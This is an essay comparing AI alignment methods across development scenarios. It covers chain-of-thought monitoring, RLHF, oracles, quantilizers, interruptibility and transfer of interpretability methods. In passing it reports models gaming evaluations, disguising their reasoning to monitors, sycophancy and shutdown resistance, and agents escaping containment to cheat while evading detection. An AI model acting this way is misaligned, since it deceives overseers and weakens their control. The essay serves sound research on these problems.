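# When AI alignment methods should be built for one scenario and when for many

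## What makes an alignment method specific to a scenario?

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Those people may be the system's developers, its users or society as a whole. An alignment method is a technique for making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking that it does.

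Alignment methods rest on assumptions about how AI will develop. For example, catching a misbehaving system by reading its written reasoning works only if future systems write their reasoning down. A scenario is a set of these assumptions, chiefly about what kind of system developers build, whether one system or many hold power, and how fast capabilities grow. A method is scenario-specific if its success depends on assumptions that hold in only some scenarios. It is scenario-agnostic if researchers intend it to work in all or nearly all plausible scenarios.

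A scenario-specific method can exploit the details of one kind of system, so it is usually cheaper and quicker to develop, but it may be useless if its scenario never occurs. Scenario-agnostic methods stay relevant whichever scenario occurs, though they are usually more expensive and harder to find and test.

### How developers train current systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A training procedure runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes, so no programmer writes the rules the network follows. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an attention mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to perform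 language tasks.

Training has two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof or program is correct.

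Developers now also train models to work through a problem in words before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, improves results on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. It also gives people something to read when they want to know why a model gave a particular answer. They have little else to go on, because a developer can inspect every weight in a model and still not know. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, and also the research that tries to increase it.

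### The dimensions of a scenario

*An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda's unfinished overview, lists four crucial considerations: timelines, prosaic alignment (research that assumes powerful AI will come from known techniques), whether takeoff is continuous, and how hard alignment is. Polarity is a fifth crucial consideration.

The paradigm is the shared approach to building leading AI systems. At present, developers train large neural networks by prediction and then by reinforcement learning. A method that applies to one part of this approach can't be used if developers drop that part. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares eleven quite different plans, all restricted to the current machine learning paradigm.

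How much change counts as a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* distinguishes paradigms of technique, roughly how people build a system, from paradigms of artefact, roughly what sort of thing they build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for AI that rivals highly skilled people across most mental work. It defines the current paradigm broadly, as systems that gain capabilities by applying learning and search to growing amounts of computation and data, with better algorithms making both more efficient. A paradigm that broad could survive a change of architecture (the internal layout of the network) that stops a particular alignment method from working, so a confident forecast that the paradigm will last doesn't settle whether the method will.

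Polarity is whether one AI system or developer is dominant (unipolar) or several are (multipolar). A method that secures a single system can fail in a multipolar world because the harm may come from interactions among many systems and organisations. Shah and colleagues call this kind of risk structural and leave it outside their plan. Competition can also make a method impractical. For each proposal, Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. A team with no lead may not be able to use it at all.

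Takeoff is the path from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. It can be slow or fast, and it may include sudden jumps. As *takes on takeoff* points out, techniques that work before a jump may stop working after it, so research done before the jump is less likely to carry over. Speed can also determine whether a method is worth a specialist's time, even if the method would work in both a slow and a fast takeoff. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a slow takeoff many alignment problems will show up early, in weaker commercial systems, and industry will put a lot of work into them, so researchers who worry about catastrophe should look for the parts that industry will neglect. In a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so these researchers would have to do most of the alignment work themselves.

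Timelines are estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. A short timeline can rule out a method just because the method takes too long to develop. For example, a method that needs fifteen years of theoretical work is of little help if powerful AI arrives in five.

The last dimension is how difficult alignment is, especially whether training tends to produce models that deceive their developers. A check that works on an honest but imperfect model may miss a dishonest one. Hubinger thinks it quite plausible that people inspecting a model's internals could catch a model that has learned a proxy for the intended goal, but unlikely that they would catch a model that is actively trying to fool them.

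Five dimensions describe a scenario only coarsely. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use much finer distinctions, such as whether a system runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether an operator can interrupt it. They also observe that safety research usually pairs an issue with one particular paradigm, so a paper that takes up an issue often adopts a scenario too. Some papers state their scenario explicitly. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* names its assumptions, including a "naive safety effort" in which companies guard against everyday misbehaviour but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover. It uses that assumption as a starting point for discussion and does not claim that it is true.

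### What four methods take for granted

Reading a model's chain of thought is a good example of a method that depends on specific facts about how the model is built and trained. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why it works. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, and while it produces one word or part of a word, information moves only upward through the stack. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only through the text the model has already written, so any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. Pre-training on human writing makes it likely, though not certain, that the model uses words in their ordinary senses. An automated system can then read the chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave.

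Each step in this argument can fail. Researchers have built experimental architectures that can reason at length in internal numbers without putting any of it into words. Heavier reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers could make the written reasoning drift away from legible English. If developers reward a chain of thought for looking good, it may reveal less about how the model reached its decision. Some dangerous actions may take little reasoning, and a model that can tell someone is reading might disguise its reasons. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent frontier models do well enough without written steps to cast doubt on the method's future. It also reports that training directly for monitorability improved it, but whether the gain survives further training is still unknown.

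Learning from human ratings depends less on the model's architecture. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe three steps: developers collect possible outputs, ask human annotators which output is better, and train the model to follow those preferences. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use the technique, and one major attraction is that it can approximate a goal that nobody knows how to specify exactly. The three steps don't require a transformer, or even text, but they do require a person who can tell which output is better. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities increasingly exceed its overseer's, and they describe a system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. The annotators must also share the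 developer's understanding of "better", and Buyl and colleagues point out that annotators typically have limited instructions and wide discretion.

A black-box behavioural test feeds inputs to a system and examines only its outputs. Testers could run one on almost anything that has an output, but they have to assume that the test matches the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate how the two can differ with an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate designs, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the seemingly relevant features of the board would never have produced this solution.

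Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. The research priorities in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) now include tests that keep working when a model can recognise them.

The mathematical theory of agents comes closest to being scenario-agnostic. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to understand problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They asked, for instance, how an agent should learn about a world it is part of, and how it can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. They say they chose formal theory because little is known about how such systems will work in detail.

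The paper acknowledges that this generality has drawbacks. Justified confidence in a system requires an account of exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Theorists can work on the first part now, but the second has to wait until the practical systems exist. The programme also assumes that powerful AI will resemble an idealised agent closely enough for the theory to describe it, and that the theory will be ready in time.

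| Method | Paradigm and architecture | Polarity | Takeoff | Timelines | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Transformer or similar, with reasoning in readable text | Covers one system at a time; rivals do not force a switch to unreadable designs | Dangerous tasks still need written steps as abilities grow | Usable now | Models do not disguise their reasoning |
| Learning from human ratings | Any system that learns from feedback | Covers one system's outputs | People can still judge the outputs | Usable now | The model learns the intended goal, not merely how to please raters |
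| Black-box behavioural tests | Almost any system with outputs | Covers one system, unless testers run several together | No large jump between the model under test and the model in use | Usable now | Models act the same when they recognise a test |
| Mathematical theory of agents | Any system that resembles an idealised agent | Centres on one agent and its programmers | Few demands, if the theory comes first | Years of work before powerful systems arrive | Few demands; it targets hard cases |

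The ranking of the four methods changes from column to column. Chain-of-thought reading is the most specific to architecture, and behavioural tests are among the least. The tests look much more fragile on difficulty, because a model of any design can defeat them by behaving well only when observed. The theory of agents has few requirements in most columns but a severe one under timelines. Calling a method scenario-agnostic without naming the dimension therefore leaves out most of the information.

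### Technique, problem and knowledge

A change of direction in AI development can make obsolete an alignment technique, the problem it addressed, or the knowledge people gained in building it, but not necessarily all three.

A technique can stop being useful while the problem it addresses remains. Interruptibility, an operator's ability to halt a running system, is an example. A method that stops a reinforcement learning agent from resisting interruption might not work on another kind of system, but operators would still want an off switch. A problem can also shrink while the technique for it still works. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system which runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its design. If developers came to reset their systems after every task, they would have much less need for a technique against slow drift.

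Knowledge can remain useful after a method and the scenario it was built for are out of date. Soares and Fallenstein give chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches a tree of possible moves by backtracking. The full tree is far too large to build, so this was not a practical technique, but it helped later programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. The example has the benefit of hindsight, and nobody can be sure which of today's theories will prove useful like Shannon's and which will prove mistaken like Poe's.

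Shlegeris came to see some well-known alignment proposals similarly. In iterated amplification (usually abbreviated IDA), a person answers questions with a model's help, the model is trained to imitate the answers, and the cycle repeats. Shlegeris once thought ordinary developers would not come up with this. He later concluded that they would obviously do the simple version by default, and that the people who proposed IDA had mainly worked out the natural limits of what developers were going to do anyway. He summarized this, with what he called slight exaggeration, as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal." On this view, the work keeps much of its value even if no lab ever uses the method.

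Chain-of-thought reading is also only partly specific to a scenario. If models stop writing their reasoning down, the technique no longer works, and detecting an intention to misbehave becomes more urgent. One lesson from the work will probably last: rewarding a model for a clean-looking chain of thought may make the text a worse guide to its decisions. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that training against any kind of monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour.

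### Two meanings of "robust"

Writers on AI safety call both models and methods robust, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues define a robust system as one that behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. This sense concerns how a model behaves across inputs. Shah and colleagues use the same sense when they write of "robust training", but they also want their overall approach to be robust to changes in the tools and software around AI models. This second sense concerns whether a method still works if AI development takes a different course.

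A method that applies to only one kind of system can still make that system behave safely in many situations. For example, post-training might produce a language model that refuses dangerous requests however users phrase them, through a procedure that works only on language models. Conversely, a behavioural test applies to nearly any system, but running the test does not make a system that fails it any safer.

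The evidence for the two properties also differs. Testers can check whether a model is robust now by giving it thousands of varied inputs, but nobody can sample future courses of AI development in the same way. Researchers can try a method on the different kinds of model that already exist, look at what happened to older methods when the field changed direction, and rely on argument for the rest.

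## Which alignment methods lost relevance when AI development changed direction?

AI development has changed direction twice since researchers began to write about alignment. In the early 2000s, people who worried about powerful AI often pictured a machine whose programmers had designed its way of thinking. In the 2010s, neural networks became the dominant approach, and researchers came to picture an agent that learns by trial and error, like the programs that mastered video games and Go. From about 2020, large language models replaced that agent as the system researchers had in mind. Each time, some alignment methods became less relevant because they were built for the earlier kind of system, while a few suited the new systems better.

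### A goal system for a self-improving machine

The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally meant to build safe AI itself. Its official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines site's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2001) designed a goal system for such a machine in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

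*Creating Friendly AI* proposes a design with a single top-level goal, Friendliness, which means roughly that the machine benefits people and does not harm them. Every other goal, including self-improvement, matters only as far as the machine predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. A machine that treats its top-level goal as correct by definition has a reason to resist any change to that goal, because the change would conflict with it. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat its goals instead as hypotheses about Friendliness, with probabilities attached. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, the programmers' statements then count as information about what Friendliness is, so a correction no longer conflicts with the machine's goals.

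Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single AI that improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours. He thought this was the most likely outcome, but he also chose hard assumptions on purpose. In the same way, a cautious engineer designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, so that it will also hold lighter loads. He listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the easier cases because such a network could not rewrite its own goals.

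When neural networks arrived, Yudkowsky's design did not fit them, although they were supposedly the easier case. He had warned readers not to take the neat boxes in his diagrams literally, but his plan still needed programmers who could decide how goals, subgoals and beliefs connect, and nobody decides that in a trained network. A method built for the most demanding scenario can therefore fail in a milder one that involves a different kind of system.

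The change of direction was only part of the reason Yudkowsky's early design lost relevance. Long before language models, he told visitors to his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The problem of building a machine that accepts correction and the idea that a machine should be unsure of its own goal both remained relevant.

### Confining an AI to answering questions

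Another plan was to let a powerful AI only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called such a system an Oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. One difficulty is that an answer influences whoever reads it. Researchers later designed an oracle that chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. Operators sometimes destroy the answer unread, and the system earns a score only then, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.

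These plans assumed that developers would want to confine their systems. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that sceptics took this for granted fifteen years earlier. Companies have since worked hard to connect their models to the internet, because a model that can browse the web and read a user's email makes more money. Some of the people who pushed for this cared about safety. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research at AI companies, describes WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web and was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, argued that a model that can look things up may be more honest.

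An older objection to keeping an AI in a box applies regardless of what developers want. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she uses its advice to build technology no human could have invented. Alice will carry out many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can in effect act in the world through her. On this argument, confining the AI tightly enough to make it safe also makes it useless.

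Researchers have revived the question-answering AI, or oracle, in a different form. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI and acknowledged that it drew on earlier work on oracles. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that the main difference is when containment begins. Earlier researchers tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the AI in containment, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

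Their system estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a processing step rewrites most text as a record that somebody claimed something, so that the system treats a person's expressed goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A guardrail then compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. It blocks the answer if

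log-odds(harm | answer) − log-odds(harm | silence) > α,

where α is a threshold that people set. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. The assumptions carry much of the weight, though. The paper specifies what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and the proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

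Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind this work, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Leading companies still build agents, but the predictor could also serve as a guardrail on somebody else's agent, so the new version depends less than the old one on developers being willing to give agents up.

### Penalties for side effects

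By the mid-2010s, researchers usually pictured an agent that maximises a numerical score, and such a score leaves out most of what people care about. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and pulls down nearby houses for materials. Nobody can list every such harm beforehand, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects.

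One proposal has the agent predict a few key features of the world twice, once assuming it carries out its plan and once assuming it does nothing. The more the two predictions differ, the more score the agent loses. Taylor and colleagues point out a serious flaw. If the agent's task is to build a house for a family, the family moving in also counts as a large change, so the agent might score better by building the house and keeping everyone out.

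*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) targets something narrower, the loss of options. The reachability of a state is the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to reach it and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach again scores 0. Smashing a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is heavy.

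A "stepwise" penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This matters if, for example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, and so the vase broke, the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. The stepwise comparison removes this incentive.

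Researchers tested these penalties in small grid worlds, where a program can list the possible states. No such list exists for the world where a language model acts. Developers mostly tell the model in words what to leave alone, and it can infer much of the rest from what it learned about people in training. The penalties never became a normal part of language-model training.

The problem these methods addressed has become more pressing as models do more on their own. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. The Scientist AI guardrail keeps part of the old idea by comparing acting with not acting. However, it covers only particular harms, so a family living in its new house would not count against an action.

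### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning was a way to avoid writing a reward function by hand. The learner observes how a person acts and works out a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function and works out how to act. Behaviour alone never determines a single reward function. A reward of zero for everything, for example, explains any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, usually that the person is more or less rational.

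Taylor and colleagues also worried about how a system would act on what it had learned. A system shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects will probably learn a simple boundary between them. If it then makes the cheapest objects that count as screwdrivers, they may be absurdly tiny.

The method was most attractive for a machine that started with no knowledge of people. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a 2019 debate among Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun over whether AI could ever come to understand human values. Models now gain some of that knowledge from pre-training on human text. Anthropic gives its model Claude a written constitution, which works only because the model has already learned fairly well what words like "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

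Developers therefore have much less need to infer human values by watching people. They still learn reward functions from human data, but they usually ask people for judgements instead. The tiny-screwdriver worry also applies to those reward functions.

### Learning from human comparisons

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. If R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, it predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

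exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximised R. Agents trained this way learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. One robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

The technique doesn't depend on video, so researchers could replace the clips with passages of text. *What just happened?* follows the work from toy environments to language models and then to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People who compared outputs preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Learning from human feedback, a safety technique, became standard for language models and played a large part in turning them into products.

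People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thinks that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. *What just happened?* argues that this is unlikely, partly because of the InstructGPT result. It also criticizes the engineering for looking much like what someone interested only in more capable AI would have done.

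The method may be unsafe despite its wide use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that it makes models less safe in one respect, because it rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge it. They cite sycophancy, in which models tell users what they want to hear, as an example of misalignment in current systems.

### Quantilizers

If a learned score is slightly wrong, the outputs with the highest scores often got those scores because of the error. Taylor and colleagues called the remedy mild optimisation, in which a system pursues a goal well enough and then stops. For example, an AI asked for 1,000 paperclips shouldn't use every resource it can find to become more certain of the count.

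Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's publication list dates to 2016, is a precise version. It starts from a base distribution, for example the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks from that fraction at random in proportion to the original probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. It follows that for any harm, however badly the score measures it,

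expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

With q at 1%, a disastrous action that a person would take once in a million times happens at most once in ten thousand. The guarantee weakens over long tasks because, if the system chooses separately at each step, a sequence of n steps can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely.

In 2016 nobody had a good base distribution of human-like actions. Pre-training supplies a rough one, so the change of direction made quantilization easier to apply. Some common practices resemble it, though they may not derive from it. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best, which makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before. InstructGPT's training penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. This penalty limits the average change but doesn't firmly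 cap how much more likely any single action can become, so it protects less well against a rare disaster.

### Circuits in image networks

Interpretability research changed subject in a similar way. Around 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied individual neurons in a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves. They also found groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, that combine simple features into complex ones. One circuit detects cars from the windows above and the wheels below.

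This work was practical because a person can often see what an image neuron responds to, and because enough neurons respond to one recognisable thing to make the neuron a sensible unit of study. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to tools that split a network's activity into cleaner features. By 2025, Anthropic's team was tracing chains of such features through one of its Claude models. Few people now map image networks neuron by neuron, but researchers still aim to explain behaviour through connected features.

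### Safe interruption

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied an agent that operators sometimes interrupt while it learns. Each interruption reduces the agent's reward, so it may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it.

Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. After each step, a method called Q-learning updates its estimate towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action).

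A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. When an operator forces the agent to stop, the forced action enters Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under suitable conditions, interruptions don't affect the policy Q-learning eventually learns, and they showed how to modify Sarsa to get the same result.

Language models can resist shutdown for other reasons. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite tests in which models resisted shutdown while they had an unfinished objective. A model can do this without a history of interruptions if it infers that it cannot finish a task after someone turns it off. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's 2014 warning that a capable system will prefer to keep existing so that it can succeed at its assigned task, which fits the test results better than the 2016 theorem does. The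 tests do not prove Russell's explanation, because a model might also imitate the wish to survive that is common in human writing. In either case, correcting the learning rule for interrupted agents does not remove the cause.

### Did language models make earlier alignment work obsolete?

Some researchers have drawn large conclusions from the arrival of language models. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Other writers went further in 2026, arguing that nearly all discussion of alignment before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey human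 intentions to a computer, and that this assumption is now false.

Much older work assumed that people would have to specify an AI's objectives in code. Taylor and colleagues treated specifying objectives as one of two main obstacles, and thought many dangers would ease if people could code a request to cure Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". A user can now type that request and expect a model to understand it.

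But not all alignment work depended on that premise. Yudkowsky's 2001 book was written long before language models, so its distinctions are not hindsight. He distinguished between getting particular decisions right, building an AI that can learn what is right, and building an AI that wants to learn it. He expected any AI clever enough to be dangerous to be capable of the learning, and he called the wanting the part unique to Friendly AI. Language models have brought great progress on the learning, but we still don't know whether a very capable model will act on what it has learned when that conflicts with another goal.

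The optimists also point to the pace of development. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models of the time were not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research likewise expect the hard part to come when people must supervise systems smarter than themselves. Much of the dispute is therefore about how suddenly AI will improve and how hard alignment will be. Those who expect a sudden jump in ability, or deceptive models, will find more of the older work relevant.

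The incidents that Bengio described in September 2026 weaken the stronger claim. In those incidents, agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Even if pre-training gives models a good grasp of human values, that grasp alone did not stop these agents from doing so.

Some research topics in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, disappeared because language models could do the tasks. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field. Christopher Callison-Burch tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. R. Thomas McCoy said that ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research". Alignment is different because a more capable model can make it harder to tell whether the model is doing what its developers intend.

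### What the surviving methods had in common

Preference learning and limits on optimisation rely on outputs and some way to score them, which almost any learning system has. The methods that faded needed something more particular, such as a goal system that programmers could design or a complete list of the world's states. Early experiments explain less of the difference, because researchers also tested side-effect penalties, which faded, in simulated worlds. The Atari games used to test preference learning were about as far from conversation as the grid with a vase used to test those penalties.

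Commercial value probably mattered more in deciding which methods survived. Preference learning made language models pleasant to use, while confinement would have made them less useful. A method's survival therefore partly reflects what companies wanted, and they may want a method that does little to make a much more powerful system safe.

An alignment method could lose relevance even if it was meant to cover every scenario. Yudkowsky designed for the hardest case he could imagine, and the design did not carry over to neural networks. Christiano, by contrast, argued for working on prosaic AI, which is a bet on one scenario. *What just happened?* judges that his prediction about how AI would develop came true, but harshly criticizes the research strategy that grew out of that prediction.

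Eight cases recalled from memory are a biased sample, since people remember methods that became famous or whose failure makes a good story. A fairer test is to take a list written before the change and check what became of each item. Taylor and colleagues listed eight research topics in 2016, and at least four have clear successors. Imitation of humans became the basis of language models. Oversight of systems by less capable overseers is now an active field, and Greenblatt says that its basic methods have worked better than he expected. Best-of-n sampling and training penalties are counterparts of mild optimisation, and researchers use shutdown tests to study the incentives that Taylor and colleagues hoped to remove. The agenda also includes Christiano's suggestion that a system should output a report with each action to help its overseer, which is similar to reading a model's chain of thought.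 The problems on the list have lasted better than the techniques. This is only one list, though, and Taylor and colleagues were deliberately looking for problems that would matter in far more capable systems.

A method's popularity is also a poor guide to whether it works. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, McCoy's research team concluded that it would not last. Question-answering AI seemed outdated until Bengio and his colleagues took it up again. Side-effect penalties could also be revived. Researchers tried them on simple agents in small grids and then moved on to other systems, so there is very little evidence about how well a penalty would restrain a modern agent.

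## Do methods built for one kind of model work on another?

A method's history reflects fashion and money as well as technical merit. Researchers can separate these influences better with experiments, in which they apply a method that works on one kind of model to another kind and measure what changes. Nearly all such experiments start from the transformer, which can look back at every earlier token (a word or part of a word).

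It has several alternatives. A recurrent network reads text in order and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory. Recent examples are RWKV and the state-space model Mamba. A diffusion language model starts from a passage of blanks and fills it in over many steps, working on all positions at once. A latent reasoning model does its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of written words.

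A method for building a tool can work on a new model even if the tool it produced for an old model does not. For example, the same method might produce a working lie detector for the new model, although the old model's detector is useless there. Most of the experiments test only the method, because researchers fit a new tool to each model.

### Probes and steering in recurrent networks

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, took three tools from transformers to Mamba and RWKV. One was steering. As a network processes text, each layer computes a set of numbers called activations. To steer a model towards a behaviour, researchers calculate

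steering vector = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it,

and add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs. The test questions covered seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and willingness to accept changes from developers. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters competed against BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and at most 0.2 in BTLM, and it did little to sycophancy or refusal in either. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent network's compressed memory, which a transformer does not have. Doing both at once helped slightly more than steering the activations alone.

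In a second experiment, closer to lie detection, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question, and correctly when the name was Alice. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the right answers to hard Bob questions. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eleven tasks, the simplest probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. For both models, it was almost perfect on judging sentiment and near chance on modular arithmetic, a task neither model could do well. A separate detector for unusual activity did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer, scoring 0.82 against 0.85.

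The third tool, the tuned lens, translates each layer's activations into a guess at the next token. It worked on both recurrent designs, and the guesses improved from layer to layer as they do in transformers.

These results are encouraging, but the models were small and the "lie" was a learned response to a keyword. A model that deceives for its own reasons might represent the truth differently, whatever its architecture.

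Methods that target a particular component have transferred less well. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested a form of steering that first finds the attention heads, the components a transformer uses to look back at earlier text, that carry information about the current task. Mamba layers have no attention heads, so the paper used the nearest equivalent. On questions that models answer from memory, steering the attention part of hybrid models helped considerably, but steering their Mamba part barely helped. Steering also had little effect on a pure Mamba-2 model. In some tests, steering the Mamba part made hybrids perform worse. But steering also made one ordinary transformer perform worse, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

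### Taking activations apart

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rebuild a model's activations from a few active "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x is the original activation, x̂ the reconstruction, and h the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Nothing in this formula mentions attention, so in principle it applies to any network with activations.

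Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and on a Mamba model with 130 million. They ran a million tokens through both and paired each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models that differed only in random starting point and training data order, and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no match.

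The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for complex themes usually matched at 0.3 to 0.8. Safety researchers care most about concepts like deception, whose features are probably complex.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature, but this figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. They measured the overlap between two features as

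J = (positions where both are active) / (positions where at least one is active).

The best match for each Mamba feature scored between 0.23 and 0.41, so even the closest pair was active together less than half the time that either was active. The cut-off of 0.35 for calling a pair "aligned" came from the same data. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs of features, and without one, nobody can tell whether 0.35 is high.

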